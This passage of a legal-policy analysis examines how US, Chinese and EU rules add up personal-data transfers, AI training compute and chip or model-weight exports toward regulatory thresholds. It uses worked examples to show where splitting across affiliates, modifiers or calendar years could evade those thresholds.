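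Neither example shows how to count a model that has memorised only some of its training data. If a company trained a model on the health records of 50,000 people and the model could reproduce those of 300, a count based on what the buyer can access would probably be 300, well below the threshold. The company would then need to test how much the model can reveal, but testing can only establish a minimum, because a more skilful user might extract more. A cautious seller would count everyone in the training data, or make sure before the sale that the model had not memorised individual records.

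### Enforcement of the US rule

*Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Companies that make restricted deals, such as vendor agreements, must commission a yearly audit and keep complete records of those deals for at least ten years. That is far longer than the twelve-month window, but the record-keeping duty, as the paper describes it, doesn't obviously cover the small earlier transfers that an inspector would need to see to check a total.

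Anderson and colleagues, of the law firm White & Case, described enforcement as "active" on 7 August 2026 but named no case brought by the Justice Department. Five days later, *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) said the program had "largely remained inert" since the Department published its guidance in April 2025, and urged the Department to bring its first civil cases. Licata helped run the program and wants Congress to fund it, so he has a reason to emphasize its neglect, but he is also likely to know how active it has been. The details he gives support his account. The administration's 2027 budget request contained no money for the program, although the Department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year.

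The lack of cases is poor evidence that companies comply. Licata cites 33 data brokers that told California they had sold data to or shared it with "foreign actors" in 2025. California law defines these as governments and businesses tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Some of those transfers may have taken place before April 2025 or involved too few people to meet the threshold. The disclosures alone don't prove a violation, but they suggest that investigators would have somewhere to start.

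Private plaintiffs have moved faster than the Department. The rule gives them no right to sue, so they are suing under the federal wiretapping law. That law normally permits someone to intercept a communication if one party to it consents, but not if the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending the data abroad in violation of the rule counts as such a purpose. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these cases, *Baker v. Index Exchange*, according to Anderson and colleagues. The decision doesn't establish that the company broke the rule. If the theory succeeds, companies may have to defend their totals in private lawsuits before the Department brings a case.

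A separate 2024 law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfers Of American Personal Information Carry Heightened Regulatory, Litigation Risks* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters under this law to 13 data brokers in February 2026. The letters concerned data that reveal whether someone serves in the armed forces, and they didn't accuse the recipients of breaking the law.

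### China's tiers

One commenter complained that the American thresholds copied China's. The Department of Justice replied that the two systems have opposite defaults. American law permits transfers except for certain deals above the thresholds, while Chinese law restricts exports unless they are small enough or otherwise exempt. China's thresholds mostly determine which procedure a sender must follow. The strictest procedure is a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

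The Cyberspace Administration of China set the first thresholds in its measures on security assessments, *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022). A sender needed an assessment once it had sent abroad personal information on 100,000 people, or sensitive personal information on 10,000. Any sender that handled personal information on more than a million people also needed one, however little it exported. Senders below all these limits could sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient under the agency's measures on standard contracts, *个人信息出境标准合同办法* (2023).

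In March 2024 the regulator changed both the thresholds and the counting period, as the law firm commentary *春和景明，波澜不惊* explains (段, 胡 and colleagues, 2024). The new provisions override the earlier measures where the two conflict but otherwise leave them in place, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. The table applies to senders that don't operate critical infrastructure. It leaves out transfers under a special exemption and "important data", a separate category that requires an assessment in any quantity.

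| Procedure | Under the 2022 and 2023 measures | Since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | 100,000 people or more; 10,000 or more for sensitive information; or any export by a sender that handles information on more than a million people | 1 million people or more; 10,000 or more for sensitive information |
| Standard contract or certification | Smaller exports | 100,000 to just under 1 million people; under 10,000 for sensitive information |
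| Neither | No general exemption for small exports | Under 100,000 people, with no sensitive information |
| Start of the count | 1 January of the previous year | 1 January of the current year |

Chinese law counts everything a sender provides to all recipients abroad toward one total, whereas an American company might have a separate allowance for each foreign buyer. The article that sets the Chinese thresholds for the standard contract does not mention affiliates, so a company that exports through several subsidiaries might have a separate total for each.

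The original counting period began on 1 January of the previous year, so it covered one year on 1 January and almost two by 31 December. A December transfer still counted throughout the following year, which prevented senders from staying under the threshold by splitting a transfer between December and January. The 2024 revision simplified the count but removed this protection.

### China's ban on splitting quantities

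Article 4 of the 2023 measures explicitly bans splitting. In the translation published by CYRILLA, an online library of digital rights law, a sender "must not split up the amount of personal information to be transferred overseas". The ban also covers other ways of using a standard contract for information that legally requires a security assessment. British Chamber Shanghai's *Guidelines for Filing of Standard Contract for the Export of Personal Information* (2023) notes that the regulator's filing guidelines repeated the ban. The 2024 provisions override the earlier measures only where the two conflict, so the ban appears to remain in force.

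Suppose a Chinese retailer sends ordinary, non-sensitive information on 900,000 customers abroad in December 2026 and on 900,000 others in January 2027. Under the current rule, the count resets to zero on 1 January, so the total is 900,000 for 2026 (if the retailer exported nothing else that year) and 900,000 for 2027 after the second batch. Each batch falls in the middle tier, so the retailer needs a standard contract or certification for each but no security assessment, even though it has exported information on 1.8 million people within a few weeks. Had it sent both batches in the same calendar year, the second would have required an assessment.

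Under the 2022 measures, the first batch alone would have required a security assessment because it was nine times the threshold. In January, the count would still have included transfers since the start of the previous year, for a total of 1.8 million.

Whether Article 4 forbids the retailer's timing is less clear. The ban covers information that should legally go through an assessment. The retailer could argue that neither year's total reaches one million, so there was no required assessment to avoid. The regulator could answer that the retailer had planned a single export of 1.8 million and divided it at New Year, which is quantity splitting in the ordinary sense. It could add that the ban would do very little if it applied only when the yearly total had already passed the threshold, since the sender would then need an assessment anyway. But even on the retailer's reading, the ban would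 still apply to, for example, a company that spreads its exports over several contracts and reports each as if it were the only one. The regulator's case would be much stronger with a contract or email showing that the retailer had planned both batches together.

Certification gives senders in the middle tier an alternative to the standard contract. The detailed certification measures took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *個人情報国外移転認証弁法* (2025), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Asia Growth Partners describes the same upper limits for certification, also counted by calendar year, so a sender whose yearly total reaches the assessment tier can't avoid the assessment by choosing certification. But certification doesn't close the gap created when the count restarts each January.

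Each system would treat the other's example differently. If a Chinese hospital sent genomic data on 60 patients abroad and then on 50 more, it would ordinarily need a contract or certification before sending the first file, because genomic data are sensitive and no amount is exempt. If an American company sold a Chinese buyer names linked to Social Security numbers for 900,000 people, that first batch would already be nine times the US threshold, so the date of a second batch would not matter.

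## How training compute is added up over a model's history

A model's training compute total has no time limit, because operations from three years ago still shape the model's weights today. Lawmakers have more trouble deciding which operations to count together. Developers train a model in several stages, sometimes starting from another company's weights, so a law that adds up compute has to specify which stages belong in the same total and which company is responsible for it.

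### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. The usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns, mostly weights) and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

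6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

If the developer trains on the same text twice, every token counts twice. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the full number would overstate their compute.

The other method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips actually reach. This method works well for a run in several stages because the developer can calculate each stage separately and add the results. Its weak point is U, which the Commission's examples assume is 50%. If the chips actually ran at 40%, the total would be a fifth lower than calculated.

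The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's threshold. The error hardly matters for a model far above or below the threshold.

### What the EU adds together

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's official online edition of the provision, *Article 51*, still gave that figure on 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the figure without a new act of parliament.

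The duties apply to the provider, meaning the company that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is below the threshold, providers have to keep a running total for the rest of the model's life.

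The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run. Any later work that the provider does on the model, or has others do on its behalf, counts as development of the same model, even after release, so renaming a later version doesn't restart the compute count. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Included in the total | Not necessarily included |
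|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Tests that only diagnose the model |
| Generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model) that the public can't access | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a larger model from which the developer distils this one |
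| | Training reward models, which score a model's answers during training |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. This makes it harder to move work from the training run to data preparation. Compute used to generate public synthetic data is excluded because, the European Commission reasons, such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This exclusion is easier to exploit because it has no exception for a developer that publishes its own synthetic data and then trains on it.

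The rule on existing weights matters most for preventing splitting. A company that continues training from weights someone else produced must include the compute used to produce them, so the total doesn't reset when a new company takes over training.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers in the way the Act does, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider might contest whether training after release counts toward the total. A recital in the Act (part of its explanatory preamble) describes the total as covering activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", whereas the Commission wants providers to keep counting throughout the model's life.

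### The one-third rule

Different rules apply when an unrelated company, which the European Commission calls a downstream modifier, changes the model. The AI Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier becomes a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes one if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

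A fraction treats large and small models alike. When a company trains an existing model on more data, P stays the same, so

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_old) = D_new / D_old

and the rule in effect asks whether the modifier has added more than a third as many tokens as the original training used. For a model trained on 3 trillion tokens, that means more than 1 trillion new ones. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were this large and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

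Many modifiers won't know the original model's training compute, because the developer hasn't published it. If they can't estimate it either, they must set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. This substitute can be much stricter than the real limit. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, the real limit is 3 × 10²⁴, but a modifier who can't find out the figure must use about 3.3 × 10²², which is 90 times lower. Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to ask for the figure, but the original developer has no incentive under this rule to provide it.

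A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the original provider can't use the one-third rule. All its later training counts toward the existing total, however small each addition. It may be unclear who is modifying a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service. The Commission would then consider who controls the weights.

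### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.) SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's list, so it is open to interpretation whether the total includes compute used for synthetic data and discarded samples.

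The law applies to "frontier developers". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the main part of the definition, which covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Because the definition includes developers that have only started training, a developer can't postpone its duties by stopping just short of 10²⁶ and calling the rest a later project, at least if it planned all the training from the start.

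Heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to large frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the threshold as $500 million in annual gross revenue. According to the summary site PolicyRisk, a developer must combine its own revenue for the previous year with that of its affiliates. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue whose parent company earns $600 million therefore counts as large, and moving the laboratory into a separate subsidiary doesn't change that.

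In the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a model needed more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to qualify as a frontier model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million at a fairly low rental price. On that estimate, a model could be well above the compute threshold and still fall outside the definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, so the June version is useful mainly as an example of drafting.

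### Two affiliates train one model

Suppose one affiliate trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and transfers the weights to another, which trains the model further with the same amount. The model's total training compute is then 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In the EU, splitting the training doesn't keep the companies under the threshold, because each share is already six times the threshold. Splitting would fail even at a tenth of the scale. If each affiliate used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company that continued the training would have to include the compute behind the weights it started from, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This requirement doesn't depend on common ownership, so the Commission wouldn't need to prove that the companies were affiliates.

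The original figures would become a real test in Europe if the Commission raised its threshold to 10²⁶. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note put a review of the threshold on the year's agenda. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) said that dozens of models would soon pass 10²⁵. It added that governments and experts had asked for an update, but the Commission had not promised one.

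California's law is less clear on the same facts. The finished model probably is a frontier model, because the total includes both the original run and later modifications. But it may not have a frontier developer, because SB 53 also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and each affiliate used only 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The law says to add affiliates' revenue together but doesn't say the same about their compute, and a court might infer that lawmakers left this out on purpose. Pooling the revenue wouldn't help the state, since revenue only determines whether a frontier developer is also a large one.

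The state could reasonably reply that if the parent company planned both stages, it intended to use the full 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, even though it split them between two subsidiaries. That argument seems stronger when there is a common plan, because otherwise any corporate group could escape the law by assigning the second stage to a different subsidiary. It is much weaker if the second affiliate decided on its own, a year later, to build on the first one's model. A short amendment could settle both situations by adding affiliates' compute together, as is done with their revenue.

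### Three modifications of 30%

Suppose a company releases a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and three unrelated firms modify it in turn, each using 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and passing the result to the next. For the second and third firms, the "original model" under the EU's rule could mean either the model the company released or the one each firm received.

| Modifier | Share of the released model's compute | Share of the received model's compute | Total afterwards |
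|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 30% | 30% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Second firm | 30% | 23% | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Third firm | 30% | 19% | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |

No firm exceeds a third on either reading, although together they have added 90%. The choice of reading makes a large difference over a longer chain. If ten firms each add just under a third of the released model's compute, the total can reach about 4.3 times the original. If each instead adds just under a third of the total compute of the model it receives, the total grows by a factor of nearly 4/3 each time and reaches almost 18 times the original. Measuring against the released model is therefore safer, although it requires later firms to know how much compute that model used.

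The released model in this example already has a provider with systemic-risk duties, but a smaller model might not. Suppose the released model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just under the EU's threshold, and an unrelated firm adds 2.9 × 10²⁴, or 32%. The total of 1.19 × 10²⁵ is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the original developer never crossed the threshold and the modifier hasn't passed the one-third mark, so the modified model may have no provider to notify the Commission.

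Because one third is only an indication, the Commission could still decide that a particular modification changed the model significantly and treat the firm as a provider. That would work for a firm whose own contribution made a large difference, but it would be harder when the change is significant only in total, because the test in the guidelines is the effect of a single modification. The guidelines also don't state whether several modifications by the same firm add up, though presumably they do.

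Lawmakers could close the gap by adding up all modifications since the last version that had a provider. The second firm would then become responsible, because its work would bring the additions to 60%. This would be fair only if the first firm had to pass on a compute figure along with the weights. Otherwise the second firm might face expensive duties because of training it knew nothing about.

The model stays well below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the state's law doesn't apply. If every figure were three times as large, the first modification would raise the total from 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.17 × 10²⁶. The result would be a frontier model on the natural reading of the law, although no single firm would have used 10²⁶ operations. The argument about a common plan wouldn't apply to firms that had no such plan.

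### A smaller model learns from a larger one

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student gets new weights, so it doesn't inherit the teacher's training history the way a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, an early student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

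Suppose training a teacher model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer then uses 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private training data with the teacher and another 6 × 10²⁴ to train a student model. Under the EU guidelines, the developer counts the last two amounts, for a total of 7 × 10²⁴, but not the teacher's training. This puts the student below the threshold, whereas including the teacher's training would bring the total to more than five times the threshold.

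There is good reason to exclude a teacher model's compute from its students' totals. A company might distil one teacher into ten students, some of them small enough to run on a phone. If each student's total included the teacher's full 5 × 10²⁵ operations, all ten would count as systemic risks, and the same operations would be counted in ten totals. But the exclusion also means that a strong student can look like a small, harmless model if judged by its compute total.

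The rules are less clear when the same company owns both models. The European Commission says that techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it defines a model broadly, to include the provider's later development work. Under that definition, a student might be another version of a teacher that already has systemic-risk status. But the annex allows providers to leave out the teacher's training compute, which would make little sense if every student were automatically part of its teacher. The guidelines don't resolve this. The Commission can still designate a student as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, whoever owns the teacher.

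SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. It counts modifications to an earlier model, and a student with new weights is hard to describe as a modified teacher, so the teacher's compute probably stays out. New York's June 2025 bill classed a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. Nobody would have had to add the two models' compute together, and the minimum cost would have excluded small students. An enforcer would still have had to show which teacher the developer used, which can be difficult if the developer used it only through an online service.

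### Why less compute isn't the same as split compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent. A developer can train a model to fail a test without making it less capable, but for a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute produces a weaker model. Staying below the threshold by training less therefore reduces the risk the law was meant to address. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability over time, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion.

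This is a convincing answer to reduction, but it doesn't answer splitting. Let c₁, c₂, … cₙ be the compute used in each stage of training. The model's capabilities depend on the physical total,

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

while its legal status depends on a recorded total, R, which includes only the stages that the law adds together. A developer who trains less lowers both C and R. A developer who splits a run lowers R and leaves C alone. In the example with two affiliates, the finished model is as capable as if one company had done all the work, because the second affiliate simply loads the weights and carries on. Only the record has changed.

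So compute is hard to circumvent only if the law makes R equal to C. The EU's rule on existing weights nearly does this for training in stages, but the one-third rule lets the two totals differ when a different company does the later training, at least for the purpose of assigning duties. R also depends on what providers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. Heim and Koessler expect help with such checks from cloud companies, which can measure a customer's chip use without seeing its data or model.

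Their recommendation to count only pre-training would widen the gap. They gave three reasons for it. Research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model so often that measuring it each time would be a burden. In 2024 this was a sensible way to reduce paperwork, but under such a rule a developer could leave out a large second stage of training by describing it as fine-tuning.

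### Whether all operations should count equally

The case for leaving out later stages has also weakened because those stages have grown. In an article co-written with people from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI notes that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers have since put far more compute into reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step, often by reinforcement learning. Compute for this stage grew roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total.

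Their main objection is that operations in different stages of training don't contribute equally to a model's capability. They compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that had additional reasoning training. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. The comparison is rough because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1-high was built on GPT-4o, and because part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer before it answers.

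DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example because its developer started from a known base model. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If an unrelated firm had done this training on someone else's model, the firm would have stayed below the EU's one-third threshold. The Commission justified that threshold by assuming that a modifier mostly trains on more data, which does not describe reasoning training well. One third is probably much too high for this kind of modification.

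Lawmakers could give each stage a different weight, as the IAEA does when it counts highly enriched uranium more heavily than low-enriched uranium. But enrichment is a physical quantity that can be measured, and nobody has a reliable conversion rate between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that the effect of one stage may depend on how well the others went, so a fixed rate may not exist. Weights would also give developers an incentive to mislabel compute, because they could lower their totals by reporting operations under a stage with a lower weight. Counting all included stages equally is crude, but developers would gain nothing by relabeling compute from one included stage to another.

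Epoch AI doesn't want regulators to abandon compute, partly because the most capable models will probably continue to come from the companies that spend the most. Like Heim and Koessler, it treats a threshold as a first filter, followed by tests of the models selected. This is a fair defence of a single threshold for large developers, but it helps less with the one-third rule. There, the compute figure is the main evidence of who has to do the testing, so a modifier below the one-third threshold may never test the model at all.

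## Limits on transfers of model weights, chips and remote access

A government trying to keep a frontier model from a rival can restrict exports of the model's weights, exports of the chips the rival would need to train its own model, or remote access to models and chips. US export policy has dealt with all three since 2025, but it counts them differently. Officials can add up chip shipments, but adding up copies of weights is pointless because a rival needs only one. Remote access moves neither chips nor weights, so officials can total a customer's use only if they know which accounts belong to that customer.

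### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its most detailed limits on AI exports in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. It also required one for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers haven't published the weights. The rule made exceptions for most ordinary trade.

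Companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Japan and Germany, could receive chips in those countries without a licence if they certified they would meet certain conditions. The Bureau kept its existing strict controls for China, Macau and other destinations under a US arms embargo. It set a cap for every other country, including India and Poland.

The Bureau counted chips in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, has a TPP of

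1,000 × 16 = 16,000

Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (2,000 × 8). The exporter adds up the TPP of all the chips in an order. Ten chips of 5,000 TPP count as much as five of 10,000, so a buyer can't get more computing power under a cap by choosing slower chips.

This holds only for chips the caps covered, which were those with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was high enough. Chips below those limits didn't count toward the caps, however many a buyer ordered.

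### Caps for countries and companies

The table shows the main limits for countries outside the allied group. The last column converts them into chips of 16,000 TPP each.

| Limit | What the Bureau added up | Period | TPP | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | Shipments from all exporters to one owner | Calendar year | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| Country cap | Licensed chips in one country | 2025–2027 | 790 million | About 49,400 |
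| Approved national company | One company's chips in one country | Total held in each quarter | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | About 39,600, rising to 316,500 |

The country cap was large enough to matter for frontier training. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 60,000 H100 chips 90 days. At that rate, a country that put its entire allocation into one cluster could finish the run in under four months. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted countries under the cap to be able to train any model short of the most advanced. The cap therefore relied partly on buyers spreading the chips among many data centres, and partly on the most advanced models requiring more and more computation.

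A chip that failed or left the country no longer counted toward the cap, so the total measured what a country had rather than everything it had ever bought. The Bureau was less clear about the period the cap covered. It described the 790 million TPP as one total for 2025 to 2027, but also said it would measure progress by adding up the TPP licensed "in a given calendar year". If the count restarted each January, a country could receive three times as much. The Bureau probably intended a single total for the whole period, since that description is more specific.

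A government could have its country's cap raised by up to 100% by promising to protect the chips. A company could also apply to become a validated end user, which received its own allocation in return for meeting security requirements and reporting regularly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that such a company's purchases would no longer count against the country's cap. By 2027 a single approved company could hold more than six times as much as the country cap allowed, and several could operate in the same country. The cap therefore limited buyers that the Bureau hadn't vetted, while a country's total depended on how many companies the Bureau approved.

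Companies from allied countries could apply for approval to build data centres in many countries at once. Approved companies could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. These percentages applied to the whole corporate group, so a company couldn't get a larger share by putting chips in a subsidiary's name. But because the limit was a share rather than a fixed amount, a company could build more abroad each time it added a data centre at home.

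### Small orders from many sellers

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised easier licensing for both large and small chip orders. For small orders, the Diffusion Rule allowed each recipient in a country outside the allied group 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year. That is about 1,700 chips, which would take almost nine years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations at the rate Heim and colleagues estimated.

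The Bureau of Industry and Security added up shipments by recipient, "even if the shipments are made by multiple exporters". Suppose three American sellers each wanted to ship 10 million TPP to the same Indian company in 2026. The first two shipments would fit within the allowance, but the third would bring the total to 30 million, so it would need a licence. Under the US data rule, each seller would have had a separate total.

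Because a seller can't see what its competitors have shipped, the Bureau relied on certificates from buyers. Before each shipment, the buyer had to certify that it would stay within its allowance, counting what it had received from all sellers. The seller had to send the certificate to the Bureau within 30 days of the export. A buyer could lie, but the Bureau could compare the certificates it received from all the sellers. The exception also didn't cover sales through distributors, which would have made it harder to see who ended up with the chips.

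The count still restarted every January, so a buyer could receive almost 3,400 of the example chips within a few days around New Year. The Bureau also didn't mention adding up affiliates' purchases when it explained the exception. It defined the recipient as the entity that owns the chips, so two subsidiaries of the same company could probably each claim an allowance.

Many separate buyers could also reach a large total together. The Bureau said it would measure a country's total by adding up the TPP it had licensed. Small orders didn't need a licence, so they apparently didn't count towards the country cap. Thirty buyers using their full allowances would receive 807 million TPP in one year, slightly more than the country could receive under licence in three.

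### Headquarters and subsidiaries

The Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. A rule based only on the delivery address would have counted a subsidiary in an allied country as an allied buyer, so the Bureau also considered where the buyer and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. It treated a German subsidiary of a Chinese company like its parent, so the subsidiary couldn't use the exception for allied countries or the allowance for small orders.

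This test is simpler than the ownership rule for data transfers, which adds up shares held by several owners. It also doesn't depend on quantity, so a Chinese parent gained nothing by dividing an order among ten foreign subsidiaries. But it has no effect on a buyer that is independent on paper and resells the chips. To address resale, the Bureau required buyers in allied countries to promise not to transfer the chips to companies from outside those countries without permission. The buyer gave this promise to the seller, who had to send it to the Bureau only if the buyer was receiving at least 253 million TPP in total, or about 15,800 of the example chips. For smaller buyers, the Bureau would have had to ask for it.

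### Why the control on weights didn't count shipments

The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later training such as fine-tuning. Above that threshold, sending even one copy abroad required a licence or an exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights might gain permanent access to all the model's capabilities, and that after one leak, further copies would be hard to stop.

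The danger from chips grows with their number. A buyer with 50,000 chips can train a model much faster than a buyer with 500, so it makes sense to allow small shipments and restrict large totals. But a second copy of a model's weights adds very little to what its holder can do. The threshold for weights therefore had to depend on a property of the model, and the Bureau used training compute to estimate how capable the model was likely to be.

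The control covered "any value learned during training" and set no minimum number of values, so splitting the weights into several files would not have avoided the licence requirement. A developer could avoid the control only by keeping the model's recorded training compute below 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau excluded compute used to collect and prepare training data from that total, but it was unclear whether the exclusion covered data produced by another model. The European Commission, by contrast, counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

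The Bureau exempted models with published weights, since anyone could already download them. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, so the effective threshold could rise whenever a developer released a stronger open model. In January 2025 the Bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it didn't set a date or a new figure for raising the threshold.

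A company could also train a published model further and keep the result closed. The Bureau exempted the result if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25% of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which makes the limit 2.25 × 10²⁵. A company trains that model for another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and privately sells the weights to a second company, which adds the same amount. Each addition is below the limit, but together they come to 3 × 10²⁵, which is above it, and bring the model's total to 1.2 × 10²⁶.

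On the natural reading, exporting the second company's model would require a licence, because the rule measured all training since the published version. The EU's one-third test is less clear here. If the first company had published its model, the rule would have counted only the training after that version. That would have done little harm, because the first company's work would already have been public.

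### Withdrawal of the rule

Companies didn't have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. The Trump administration began to rescind it two days earlier, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The caps are therefore good examples of how to define a total, but they provide no evidence of how well such totals would work in practice.

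The Bureau told its staff not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, but this did not remove the rule from the regulations. In January 2026, eight months after the announcement, the Bureau amended the numbered paragraph in which the rule had set its policy for China, which suggests that some of the rule's text was still there. The control on model weights may also have remained, but developers had little reason to expect a penalty for violating it.

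### Chip sales to China since January 2026

The next limit on quantity came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China and Macau. The policy took effect on 15 January 2026 and covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued in a bureau statement (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry.

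An exporter must show that the chips sent to China and Macau will amount to no more than half of those shipped to American customers for use in the United States. For each chip model,

E ≤ 0.5 × U

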